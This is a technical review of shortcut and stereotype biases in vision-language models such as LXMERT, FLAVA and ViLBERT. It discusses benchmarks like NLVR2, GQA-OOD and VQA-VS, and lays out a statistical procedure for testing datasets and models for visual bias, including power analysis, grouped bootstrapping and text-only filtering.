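An object's name can also mislead a model when the object in the image looks atypical. Malik and Johansson (2022), in *Controlling for Stereotypes in Multimodal Language Model Evaluation*, tested this with VisualBERT, LXMERT and FLAVA, a 2022 model that processes image patches rather than detected objects. They found two pictures of each of 109 objects that people associate with one colour, one showing it in its usual colour and one in another. The models had to fill in the last word of a sentence such as "The color of this tomato is".

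The researchers added two controls. A black image shows what a model answers without any visual information, and 19 neutral objects, such as cars and houses, show whether it can name colours when there is no typical one. All figures are percentages:

| | VisualBERT | LXMERT | FLAVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right colour, usual-coloured object | 23 | 72 | 74 |
| Right colour, unusual-coloured object | 8 | 11 | 69 |
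| Same answer for both pictures | 50 | 76 | 6 |
| Usual colour given for a black image | 28 | 69 | 8 |
| Right colour, neutral object | 0 | 47 | 89 |

LXMERT and FLAVA would have seemed equally good if the test had contained only objects in their usual colours, such as yellow bananas and red tomatoes. They differed when given a black image instead of a picture of the object. LXMERT still gave the usual colour 69% of the time, so its 72% with a picture is almost no evidence that it used the picture.

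LXMERT got 9 of the 19 neutral objects right, which suggests that it can recognise colours to some extent. If it had read colours equally well from the unusual pictures, it would have scored about 47% on them instead of 11%. A word like "tomato" seems to override visual information that LXMERT could otherwise use about half of the time. With only 19 objects, the 47% could be off by ten points or more, but the gap is too wide for this to matter much.

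VisualBERT performed poorly throughout. Even with the right picture, it scored slightly below the roughly 25% it would have got by always guessing the most common colour. Malik and Johansson think this confirms earlier findings that VisualBERT learned too little from images and mostly answers as plain BERT would.

They ran a similar test with gender. They paired each of 50 sentences with a picture of a man and one of a woman, and the model filled in a word such as "he" or "she". One sentence describes a therapist, a job stereotyped as female. Averaged over all the sentences, replacing the woman with the man raised the share of male answers by 62 percentage points for FLAVA and 24 for LXMERT, but lowered it by 6 for VisualBERT. (These averages were calculated for this report from the published group results.) Stereotypes explain less here, because LXMERT and VisualBERT preferred male words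 even in sentences about stereotypically female activities.

Both tests ask the pretrained networks to fill in blanks, using one wording per object and small sets of pictures. A model fine-tuned to answer questions might rely more on the image. LXMERT's behaviour is still consistent with its bias toward small numbers in the VALSE counting tests.

### Misleading and uninformative cues

In the picture of the green tomato, the usual colour is a misleading cue because following it leads to the wrong answer. NLVR2's balanced subset only makes an image cue uninformative, so a model that follows it is right half of the time. This difference greatly affects scores.

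The earlier example for NLVR2 had a model that follows a cue on 20% of the questions and is right on 70% of the rest. Its accuracy depends on how often the cue is right:

| Test set | Cue is right | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 72% |
| Cue uninformative, two possible answers | 50% | 66% |
| Cue uninformative, ten equally likely answers | 10% | 58% |
| Cue always misleading | 0% | 56% |

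The same model with the same bias loses 6 points in one test and 16 in another, so the increase from LXMERT's small losses on the balanced subset to its larger losses on visual question answering does not show that it became more biased. With open answers, an uninformative cue also lowers accuracy almost as much as a misleading one, because a guess is unlikely to be correct.

A misleading subset is more sensitive than a balanced one, but a model can exploit it by doing the opposite of what the cue suggests. If the usual answer is always wrong, a model can score better by avoiding it, even without looking at the image. This doesn't help on the balanced subset, where the cue and its opposite are each right half of the time.

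VQA-CP v2 is a version of VQA v2 whose test answers are distributed almost inversely to its training answers. In *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*, Si, Meng and colleagues (2022) explain that some methods for reducing bias exploit this by answering mostly "yes" when the usual training answer is "no". One such method, LMH, was applied to UpDown, a 2018 model that answers from detected objects, and raised its score on VQA-CP v2 from 41.6% to 52.0%. On VQA-VS, which Si and colleagues built without inverting the answers, LMH lowered UpDown's ordinary score from 65.2% to 56.9% and its average on rare answers from 46.8% to 45.9%. Dancette and colleagues and Kervadec and colleagues also found that such methods barely helped, or lowered scores, on their own tests.

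### Questions on which simple rules fail

Dancette and colleagues searched the training data for combinations of question words, detected objects and an answer that occur in at least about eight examples. They kept as rules those that predict the answer with at least 30% accuracy. Some rules use only the image, such as one that predicts "yes" whenever it contains a frisbee, a tree, a hand and a cap. Their test, VQA-CounterExamples, consists of the questions on which all of these rules fail.

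They also combined the rules into a simple classifier, which lets the matching rules vote. The table compares it with ViLBERT, the nearest model to LXMERT that they tested:

| | All questions | All rules wrong | At least one rule right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules combined | 42.3 | 0.0 | 61.1 |
| Image-only model | 23.7 | 1.6 | 33.6 |
| Question-only model | 44.1 | 11.6 | 58.6 |
| ViLBERT | 67.8 | 39.2 | 80.5 |

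The zero in the first row is a result of how the questions were chosen, not a finding. The image-only model's sharp drop is nearly as predictable, because "yes" and "no" are much rarer answers among the questions where the rules fail.

ViLBERT beats the question-only model by 27.7 points on the examples where every mined rule is wrong, compared with 23.7 points on the full set. Combining the image with the question evidently helps ViLBERT even when the rules fail.

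A rough calculation confirms that shortcuts of this kind can't explain the whole gap between the last two columns. Suppose that ViLBERT copied the combined rules on a share $q$ of the questions and was otherwise equally accurate on both groups. Then

$$0.611\,q = 0.805 - 0.392, \qquad q \approx 0.68$$

and to reach 39.2% where the rules fail, ViLBERT would need an accuracy of about 121% on the remaining questions. So the questions where the rules fail must be harder, or ViLBERT must use shortcuts that work better than the combined rules, or both. The examples in which it repeats a rule's wrong answer remain good evidence that it uses some of them.

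### Rare answers

GQA-OOD, the test that Kervadec and colleagues built from GQA, picks out questions with unusual answers. ("OOD" stands for out of distribution, meaning that the test examples differ in distribution from the training examples.) They grouped similar questions, such as those about the colour of roses, and measured how uneven the answers in each group are. With $d$ different answers that have shares $p_1, \dots, p_d$, their measure is

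$$\bar e = \frac{-\sum_i p_i \log p_i}{\log d}$$

The measure equals 1 when all answers are equally common. They kept groups that scored below 0.9 and called an answer rare if it occurs at most 1.2 times as often as the group's average. For 100 roses in the proportions imagined earlier, the measure is about 0.73, so the group is kept. Each answer occurs about 33 times on average, which puts the limit at 40, so "white" and "yellow" are rare and "red" is common.

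| | Common answers | Rare answers |
|---|---|---|
| Question-only network | 34.8 | 24.0 |
| UpDown | 49.1 | 42.1 |
| MCAN | 53.4 | 46.5 |
| LXMERT | 57.7 | 49.8 |

LXMERT scored highest on both the common-answer and rare-answer questions, but its accuracy was 7.9 points lower on the rare ones. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since the test has 1,733 questions with common answers and 1,063 with rare ones, which gives a standard error of roughly 1.9 points. When Kervadec and colleagues counted only the rarest answers as rare, the models' accuracy fell to about 30 points below their overall score.

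Si and colleagues extended this method to VQA v2 and to cues in the image. For each question in VQA-VS, they found the word or object most strongly associated with the answer. If $f$ counts how often something occurs among $K$ examples, the strength of the association between an object $o$ and an answer $a$ is

$$\log \frac{f(o,a)}{f(o)\,f(a)/K}$$

They then grouped the test questions in nine ways, for instance by question type, by key object or by a pair of objects, and collected the rare answers in each grouping. LXMERT scored 72.2% on the ordinary test questions and averaged 53.7% on the nine sets:

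| Questions grouped by | Groups in training data | LXMERT on rare answers |
|---|---|---|
| Question type | 65 | 36.5 |
| Key object | 81 | 37.7 |
| Pair of objects | 3,995 | 46.4 |
| Question type and object | 4,992 | 53.5 |
| Keyword | 16,932 | 52.0 |
| Question type and keyword | 61,020 | 63.2 |
| Keyword and object | 101,042 | 62.5 |
| Pair of keywords | 119,900 | 64.2 |
| Question type, keyword and object | 183,683 | 67.4 |

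Si and colleagues conclude from the lower scores that models have learned all nine kinds of shortcut, but the table doesn't support so strong a conclusion. LXMERT's drop in score on the key-object set depends mainly on how coarse the grouping is, so it isn't good evidence of a strong visual bias. Images that share only a potted plant come with many kinds of questions, so the common answers in that group are likely to be the common answers overall, such as "yes". Removing those leaves mostly open questions, which are harder whether or not a model associates potted plants with particular answers.

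About 79% of the questions in the question-type set are also in the key-object set, which supports the same conclusion. Si and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the shortcuts, and that the image annotations, which cover 81 kinds of object, are too coarse to capture some visual cues.

Madaan and colleagues' results for FIBER have the same weakness:

| Input to FIBER | Ordinary questions | Average on the nine sets |
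|---|---|---|
| Image only | 25.9 | 7.4 |
| Question only | 43.8 | 22.0 |
| Separate models, combined | 57.6 | 40.2 |
| Both together | 68.0 | 46.0 |
| Both together plus the separate models | 68.6 | 48.7 |

FIBER lost 22 points and the older LXMERT lost 18.5, but the comparison is unfair to FIBER. For this task, Madaan and colleagues trained only a classifier on top of FIBER's pretrained encoders, whereas they fine-tuned the whole model for NLVR2.

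In the last row, adding the image-only and question-only models raised FIBER's score on rare answers by 2.7 points. This is odd if the nine sets purely test bias, because the added models should make FIBER more inclined to guess from one input and so lower that score. Even models that never compare the question with the image reached 40.2%, most of FIBER's score. They can get many unusual answers right by adding up the evidence from each input, for example when a question asks for an animal and the image shows a zebra.

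### Whether rare answers are simply harder

A model may do worse on rare answers for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. A blue rose may be harder to recognise than a red one, and the model has seen fewer examples of it. Wrong labels also tend to be more common among rare answers, because a labelling mistake usually produces an unusual answer. The questions on which all of Dancette and colleagues' rules fail make up about 30% of the validation set. If 3% of all labels were wrong and nearly all of those were in this group, about a tenth of the group's labels would be wrong.

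Kervadec and colleagues have some evidence against the objection. They trained a smaller network, similar to LXMERT, on annotated objects instead of a detector's output, and its accuracy hardly depended on how rare the answer was. Questions with rare answers are therefore no harder to answer once a model knows what is in the image. The relevant objects may still be harder to recognize, which would lower LXMERT's score on these questions even if it had no preference for common answers.

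The kind of mistake helps to distinguish between these explanations. LXMERT gave a common answer when a rare one was correct on 25% of questions, and on 42% under a much narrower definition of "rare". A model whose only problem was poor visual recognition would also make some of these mistakes, since common answers are more often available to guess.

Experiments that change the training data provide better evidence, because the test questions and their difficulty stay the same. Kervadec and colleagues trained UpDown on GQA's balanced training set and on same-sized samples of the original, less balanced set. With the less balanced data, overall accuracy fell only from 60.7% to 59.8%, but accuracy on rare answers fell from 45.4% to 41.9%, and on the rarest from 24.6% to 18.3%. Si and colleagues similarly varied the proportion of common answers in UpDown's training data while keeping the total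 fixed, and found that the model did worse on rare answers as that proportion rose.

Neither experiment fully separates a learned preference for "red" from too little training on "blue", but they show that uneven training data cause part of the loss on rare answers. For LXMERT, the 7.9-point gap on GQA-OOD probably reflects both effects as well as harder images, and nobody has measured how much each contributes.

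### Which current models trust the scene

Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, addressed the difficulty problem by asking two questions about the same edited image. They tested 40 open vision-language models on whether a given object is present. To measure how much a model relies on the surrounding scene, they erased the object from a photograph and left the things that usually accompany it. For example, they might remove the remote control from a living room but keep the sofa and television.

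They ask the model about the missing remote, and separately about an absent object that has nothing to do with the scene, such as a fork. The right answer is "no" both times, and any traces of the editing are the same. The model's reliance on the scene is

$$R = P(\text{wrong about the remote}) - P(\text{wrong about the fork})$$

A model that answers "yes" to every question has a reliance of zero, because it is wrong both times. Mohammad and Younis account for this tendency separately.

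Models that relied more on misleading image content also more often reported objects that the scene suggested but that were absent from unedited photographs. Across 18 models, the rank correlation was 0.78, and 0.77 after accounting for a general tendency to answer "yes". The relationship was weaker on DASH-B, a set of web images chosen to mislead models. After accounting for the same tendency, the correlation was 0.47 across 30 models, and there was none across the nine that were not used to design the measure of reliance.

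A model that resists one cue may be misled by another. Mohammad and Younis also tested photographs overlaid with sentences that denied the presence of a visible object. The models most influenced by the sentences were not the ones most influenced by the scene (the correlation was −0.34, with a margin of error that included zero). Ranking models from most to least biased therefore makes little sense without naming the cue.

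The best model also depends on how often the cue misleads. In their benchmark, half of the questions have one answer and are never misleading. The other half have the opposite answer, and some of them are misleading. With $d$ as the misleading share of all questions, expected error is

$$E(d) = \tfrac12 e_O + \tfrac12 e_N + d\,(e_C - e_N)$$

where $e_C$ is the model's error on misleading questions, $e_N$ its error on harmless questions with the same answer, and $e_O$ its error on the other half. Imagine model A with errors of 45%, 5% and 10%, and model B with 20%, 12% and 12%. When nothing misleads, A is better, at 7.5% against 12%. Once more than about 14% of the questions mislead, B is better, and at 50% it has an error of 16% against A's 27.5%.

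Mohammad and Younis used this idea to choose models for new sets of photographs in which 80% of the questions were misleading. On Objects365 and OpenImages, the models they chose had an average error of 18.8%, compared with 30.4% for models chosen by their error on the original labelled questions. On COCO, their method made no clear difference, contrary to their prediction. The models chosen by either method had errors of about 6.5%, because nearly all of the models answered the misleading COCO questions correctly. Scene context is therefore still a problem for current open models, but much less so on some photographs than on others. The study covers only questions about whether objects are present, not about their colour or number.

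### Five-legged animals and reversed games

The rest of an object can mislead a model about one of its parts. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested five models on pictures of animals with an extra leg, such as a three-legged bird or a five-legged mammal. The models counted the legs correctly 2.1% of the time on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model, answered correctly on none of the animals, 2.0% of the altered logos and 10.4% of the altered flags.

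Scores this close to zero suggest that the models fall back on the usual number, as LXMERT did with the colour of tomatoes. A model that was just bad at counting would sometimes answer five by chance. Poor vision may also contribute. The models did slightly worse on birds than on mammals, and a bird's thin legs may be harder to detect, according to the study.

*Beyond Perception Errors* (Alam, 2026) tests models on images of finished games, such as noughts and crosses, and asks them to name the winner or loser. The image stays the same, but the prompt gives either the usual rule or a reversed one in which, for example, three in a row loses. Across 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, accuracy averaged 67.1% under the usual rules and 52.5% under the reversed ones.

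An added calculation puts a rough number on the habit. Suppose that models read the boards equally well in both cases, with accuracy $s = 0.671$, but apply the usual rule to a share $q$ of the reversed games. Their accuracy on those games is then

$$(1-q)s + q(1-s) = s - q(2s - 1)$$

which equals 52.5% when $q$ is about 0.43. For Molmo2-4B, an open model that scored 63.3% and 34.1%, the figures are what one would expect if it ignored the reversal completely.

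Step-by-step reasoning raised the averages to 85.0% under the usual rules and 74.1% under the reversed ones, which gives a share of about 16% by the same calculation. Even without such reasoning, replacing "winner" and "loser" with meaningless tags nearly closed the gap, at 65.4% and 63.1%. The gap returned when Alam explained which tag meant a favourable outcome and which an unfavourable one. It also appeared when the models received the boards as text, at 69.2% and 58.6%, so much of this habit comes from the wording of the question rather than from the image.

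## How should a new model or dataset be tested for visual bias?

To test a dataset for visual bias, researchers can check whether images that appear several times tend to keep the same label, and whether a model trained on the images alone can predict the answers. To test a model, they can compare its accuracy on examples where an image cue can help and on examples where it can't. Reliably detecting a three-point accuracy gap takes roughly 3,300 independent examples in each group, and NLVR2's balanced development subset has only 2,300.

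### The steps in order

This procedure extends the one Suhr and Artzi used for NLVR2 by adding probes, edited examples and repeated training runs. A probe is a partial-input baseline, such as an image-only model. An image cue predicts the correct answer half the time in a cue-neutral subset, such as NLVR2's balanced subset, and tends to predict it in a cue-favourable subset, such as the unbalanced one.

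| Step | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Do images recur with different texts? | The existing data are enough for steps 2 and 4. | New texts, matched images or filtering must take their place. |
| 2. Do recurring images keep the same label more often than chance? | Something about the images influences the labels, perhaps only in the setting where people wrote the texts. | Any image cue is weak, provided that there are thousands of recurring images. |
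| 3. Does a probe with one input beat the best constant answer? | A model could learn to answer partly from that input alone. | This probe found no cue. A stronger one might, and cross-modal shortcuts escape both probes. |
| 4. Are the cue-neutral and cue-favourable subsets large enough? | Comparing them can reveal a gap of the size that matters. | Only a large gap would show up. |
| 5. Is the model more accurate on the cue-favourable subset? | It uses the cue, or that subset is easier. | It gains little from the cue, within the margin of error. |
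| 6. Does accuracy fall on slightly edited examples? | The model relies on something that the edits disturb, or the edited examples are harder. | It can handle these edits, possibly with a shallow rule. |
| 7. Does the gap persist over several training runs? | It comes from the data and the training method. | It may be an accident of one run. |

### Recurring images and their labels

Exact copies of an image are easy to find by comparing files. Resized or cropped copies are harder to find, and the usual method is to turn each image into a vector with a network and search for nearly identical vectors. It helps to record which images occur in both the training and the test data, because a model could memorise their labels.

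The chance rate of agreement depends on how common each label is. If a share $\pi_k$ of the examples has label $k$, two independent labels agree with probability $\sum_k \pi_k^2$. In a true-or-false dataset, this is 50% if the labels are equally common and 68% if 80% of the examples are true. An agreement rate of 65% would therefore clearly indicate bias in the first case but not in the second.

A small excess can hide a fairly useful cue. By the earlier calculation for a perfect guesser, when labels are evenly split and agree at a rate $A$, knowing the writers' preferences completely would allow an accuracy of up to

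$$\tfrac12 + \sqrt{\tfrac12\left(A - \tfrac12\right)}$$

Even an agreement rate of 51% allows an accuracy of up to 57%, and a rate of 55% allows up to 66%. About 800 repeated images are enough to detect a 55% rate with 80% probability, but detecting a 51% rate takes nearly 20,000. Few datasets have as many repeats as NLVR2's training data. With only a few hundred repeated images, a normal agreement rate is weak evidence that a dataset is free of visual bias.

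### Training the probes

It also helps to train the probe's network on both inputs. If the network fails even then, its failure on the images alone is not evidence against visual bias.

Many newer benchmarks have no training data. For these, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, propose cross-validation on the test questions. They train a model on four fifths of the questions, score it on the remaining fifth, and repeat this until every question has been scored once. They used Qwen2-7B, a language model that received only the text. Training raised its score from 24.7 to 42.7 on VSI-Bench, which asks about objects and distances in videos of rooms. More than half of that benchmark's counting questions have the answer "2". On MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions, training made almost no difference (34.2 before, 33.6 after), although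 GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images. The text of VSI-Bench therefore contains patterns that a model can learn, while models that succeed on MMMU without images rely mostly on what they already know.

The same method works with images in place of text, but all examples with the same image must be in the same part. Otherwise the probe can memorise images, which would make it right about 63% of the time on NLVR2's repeated pairs and wrong nearly every time on a balanced subset. Grouping matters even for text. When Brown and colleagues kept all questions about a room in the same part, the score of a simpler probe on VSI-Bench fell from 43.0 to 38.8.

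Srikanth and Rudinger call successful probes "agnostic warning signs", since other models may or may not use the cue.

### Image-only probes on unanswerable questions

Most current checks withhold the image and so look for language bias. He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, also withheld the question. They studied datasets that test whether a model notices when an image doesn't contain the answer to a question. Their probe, a small network that used the internal features of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, predicted whether each example was labelled "answerable" or "unanswerable".

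They report the probe's AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If $s$ is the probe's score for "unanswerable", $x^+$ a random unanswerable example and $x^-$ a random answerable one,

$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(x^+) > s(x^-)\big) + \tfrac12 P\big(s(x^+) = s(x^-)\big)$$

Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and a probe that ranks every unanswerable example above every answerable one gets 100%. Unlike accuracy, AUROC doesn't depend on how common each label is or on the threshold used to separate them.

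| Dataset | How its makers created unanswerable examples | Question only | Image only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TUBench, tables | Blanked out cells in the table | 50.0 | 100.0 |
| MM-UPD, incompatible images | Paired questions with images from other sources | 50.0 | 84.0 |
| MM-UPD, missing options | Removed answer options | 100.0 | 49.8 |
| UNK-VQA, all parts | Edited images or questions in several ways | 50.9 | 53.2 |
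| VAD-R, their own | Wrote questions about unedited photographs | 48.1 | 47.2 |

In the first two rows, the image alone helps a great deal in predicting the label, while the question alone doesn't help at all. This is expected if each question appears once with a suitable image and once with an altered or unrelated one. NLVR2 has the same asymmetry, but it is much milder. A blank cell is an obvious sign that a table has been altered, so a probe can detect it without the question.

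Such strong image cues occur in only two of the 12 parts of the existing datasets. The other ten have image-only AUROCs between about 50% and 65%.

The result for VAD-R is reassuring but not very precise. With 150 examples of each kind, the standard error of an AUROC near 50% is about 3.3 points, so the true figure could be as high as 54%. The probe also trained on only about 240 examples in each round, which is enough to detect an obvious cue such as blanked-out cells but possibly too few to detect a faint preference for certain scenes. He and Chen filtered their questions with a text-only probe, which does not directly remove image cues. Their use of unedited photographs more likely explains why the images reveal so little.

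### How many examples the comparison needs

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an effect that really exists. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) presents evidence that experiments with too little power are widespread in language research. For two independent subsets of equal size, with accuracies $U$ (cue-favourable) and $B$ (cue-neutral), the number of examples needed in each is about

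$$n = \frac{(z_{0.975} + z_{0.80})^2\,\big[U(1-U) + B(1-B)\big]}{(U-B)^2}$$

The values $z_{0.975} = 1.96$ and $z_{0.80} = 0.84$ correspond to the usual 5% significance level and a power of 80%. For accuracies of 76.5% and 73.5%,

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.180 + 0.195)}{0.03^2} \approx 3{,}270$$

This figure and the ones that follow are added calculations, not published results. The number needed grows with the inverse square of the gap:

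| Gap at about 75% accuracy | Examples needed in each subset |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,200 |
| 3 points | 3,300 |
| 2 points | 7,400 |
| 1 point | 29,400 |

With subsets the size of those in NLVR2's development set, a test has about a 74% chance of detecting a true three-point gap and about a 41% chance of detecting a true two-point gap. Finding no significant gap on this set alone is therefore very weak evidence against a two-point gap.

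*evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, includes this kind of power calculation. It also corrects for multiple comparisons, which matters when someone tests several models on several subsets and reports whichever gap stands out.

### Resampling whole groups

The ordinary standard error formula assumes that examples are independent, but examples that share an image are not. If a model always follows an image cue, it gets both examples of an image right or both wrong on the cue-favourable subset, so 3,000 examples carry only as much information as 1,500, and the formula gives a standard error that is too small. On the cue-neutral subset, the model gets exactly one of each two right, so its score is always 50% and the formula gives a standard error that is too large.

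The bootstrap avoids this problem by imitating the collection of new data. For subsets built from recurring images, it works like this:

1. Treat each image, with all of its examples, as one group. (For NLVR2 a group is an image pair.)
2. From each subset, draw as many groups as it contains, at random and with replacement. A group drawn twice counts twice.
3. Compute both accuracies and the gap between them.
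4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the gaps as a 95% interval.

*RAVEN-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about aerial videos, uses the same method with 100 pairs of videos, each with its 12 questions. It recomputes every difference within each draw, because subtracting the ends of two separate intervals would give the wrong margin. *SPARC* (2026), a study of matching images with captions, likewise draws the images first, then adds their captions and test results.

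The groups must be larger if images are related, so for NLVR2 it is safer to draw whole sets of four image pairs. One set may contribute to both subsets, so each draw should cover the two subsets together.

This widens the interval by varying amounts. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which compares research ideas written by language models, intervals became 11% to 27% wider when the resampling kept six related comparisons together. For planning, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) multiplies the required sample size by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, the factor applied earlier to NLVR2's sets of photographs. With the values of $m$ and $\rho$ used there, the required sample rises from 3,270 examples to about 4,400.

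### Difficulty, edits and training runs

Besides measuring how well people do on each subset, one can check for a difference in difficulty by training one copy of the model on ordinary data and another on the same amount of data in which every image has both labels equally often. If the gap between subsets is smaller for the second copy, that reduction can't be due to difficulty, because both copies answer the same test examples. NLVR2 has enough data for this, since 12,599 of the training pairs that appear twice have each label once, which makes 25,198 examples.

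Contrast sets are the next step, ideally with as many true examples as false ones and separate scores for edited images and edited texts.

The bootstrap intervals describe one trained model, so they leave out the variation from training it again. For NLVR2, that variation amounts to roughly 0.7 points on the gap, out of a total standard error of about 1.2. Averaging five runs would reduce the total to

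$$\sqrt{(1.2^2 - 0.7^2) + \frac{0.7^2}{5}} \approx 1.0$$

Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of test examples, so more runs would hardly reduce it. For the same reason, five runs on the same 2,300 examples are not equivalent to one run on 11,500 examples.

### When no image appears twice

The most reliable solution is to collect the missing examples, so that each image has texts with different answers. If writers simply add a false sentence to every photograph, though, the false sentences may share a style that gives them away. Swapping existing sentences avoids this:

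| | Photograph A | Photograph B |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence written for A | true | false |
| Sentence written for B | false | true |

After the sentences are swapped, every sentence and every photograph appears with both labels, true and false, so a rule that uses only the sentence or only the photograph is right exactly half the time. People have to check that the swapped sentences are false. Similar photographs make better pairs, because a sentence about dogs is too easy to reject for a photograph of a train.

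Matching existing examples takes less work. For each true example, one finds a false example with a very similar image and keeps both. Matching does not guarantee that an image-only model will score 50%, because small differences between the images could still contain the cue. One should therefore check that an image-only probe trained on other data scores about 50% on the matched examples. One can also match examples by the probe's score, which neutralises the cue that this probe found but not necessarily others.

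The third option is to remove examples that models can answer from part of the input. This has become common practice, and the part withheld is nearly always the image.

### Filtering in current benchmarks

To build DatBench from 33 existing datasets, the company DatologyAI had 27 models with up to about ten billion parameters answer every question without its image (DatologyAI team, 2026, *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations*). The team then removed questions that too many models had got right. For most open questions, one correct answer was enough for removal. For multiple-choice questions, the threshold was usually five or six models, to allow for lucky guesses.

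This removed 254,146 of 471,120 questions, or 54%. The share was 72% for general questions about images and 16% for questions about tables and diagrams. The overall figure depends heavily on VQA v2, which supplies about 97% of the general questions. Without the general category, the share removed was 38%.

The 72% also overstates what any one model can answer without the image. VQA v2 contains many yes-or-no questions, and the team treated them as open questions. Suppose the answer to a question is "yes" for one image and "no" for another. A model that doesn't see the images and gives the same answer both times gets at most one right. But among 27 models, some will probably say "yes" and others "no", and the filter then removes both examples, even though the pair is perfectly balanced.

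Lucky guesses are a problem for the multiple-choice questions too. If 27 models each chose one of four options independently at random, more than six would be right on 53% of the questions. If they all made the same guess, that figure would be 25%. A limit of six could therefore remove many sound questions, unless the team counted a model as right only if it answered correctly for every order of the options, as it does when scoring models on such questions. If the guesses were independent, a limit of ten would reduce the losses to about 5%.

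*MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) uses a more forgiving rule. It had five models answer 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks eight times each without the images, then removed yes-or-no questions with an average accuracy above 80% and other questions with an average accuracy above 50%. This removed 9,465 questions (40.7%). Text-only accuracy was 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU. Even if five models each guessed at random on a four-option question and repeated that guess all eight times, their average accuracy would exceed 50% only about 10% of the time.

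### What filtering costs

The result depends on the models used for filtering. DatBench's largest models are much smaller than the leading ones, which can answer more questions from general knowledge. Yuan and colleagues expect to have to repeat their later filtering steps as models improve. The type of probe also matters. Brown and colleagues found that their language model and a simpler statistical probe selected largely different questions for removal.

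Filtering also changes how difficult a benchmark is and what it covers. Average scores fell by 20.3 points from the original questions to MMGist, but this drop doesn't measure how much models had gained from language bias, because a later step removed questions that nearly all models got right *with* the image. Removing those questions lowers scores regardless of why the models got them right. The ranking of models barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In a trial on VSI-Bench, Brown and colleagues used hand-written rules to remove 54% of the questions, including 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones.

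They handled this better than most by comparing their filter with random removal of the same number of questions. For a model trained on similar questions, having the video added 12.4 points before filtering, 16.7 after filtering, and 12.4 after random removal. With an automated version of the filter, it added 14.1 to 14.7 points. So it mattered which questions were removed, though the model still scored 32.0 without the video, down from 44.7.

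Some of the discarded questions are reasonable tests of science, even though they are bad tests of vision. For example, one AI2D question asks how many stages a mosquito's development has, and someone who knows the answer doesn't need the diagram. MMMU is a benchmark of expert knowledge, and MMGist keeps only 15.7% of it after all of its filters. Those filters would be a poor fit for measuring knowledge.

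Finally, removing questions can create new cues. Suppose 90 of 100 photographs of toilets show white ones. A model that can't see the images will answer "white" every time, so a filter that removes the questions it gets right will keep only the ten toilets in other colours. A model can then exploit the filtered dataset by never answering "white". Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their pruning could have such effects, and they did not rerun their probe on the remaining questions.

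A filtered dataset may still be easy for a model with the full input, even if a new probe fails on it. Feng and colleagues give the example of SWAG, a text dataset whose makers selected wrong answers that fooled a group of simple classifiers, some of which received only part of the input. BERT, which received all of it, solved the dataset easily.
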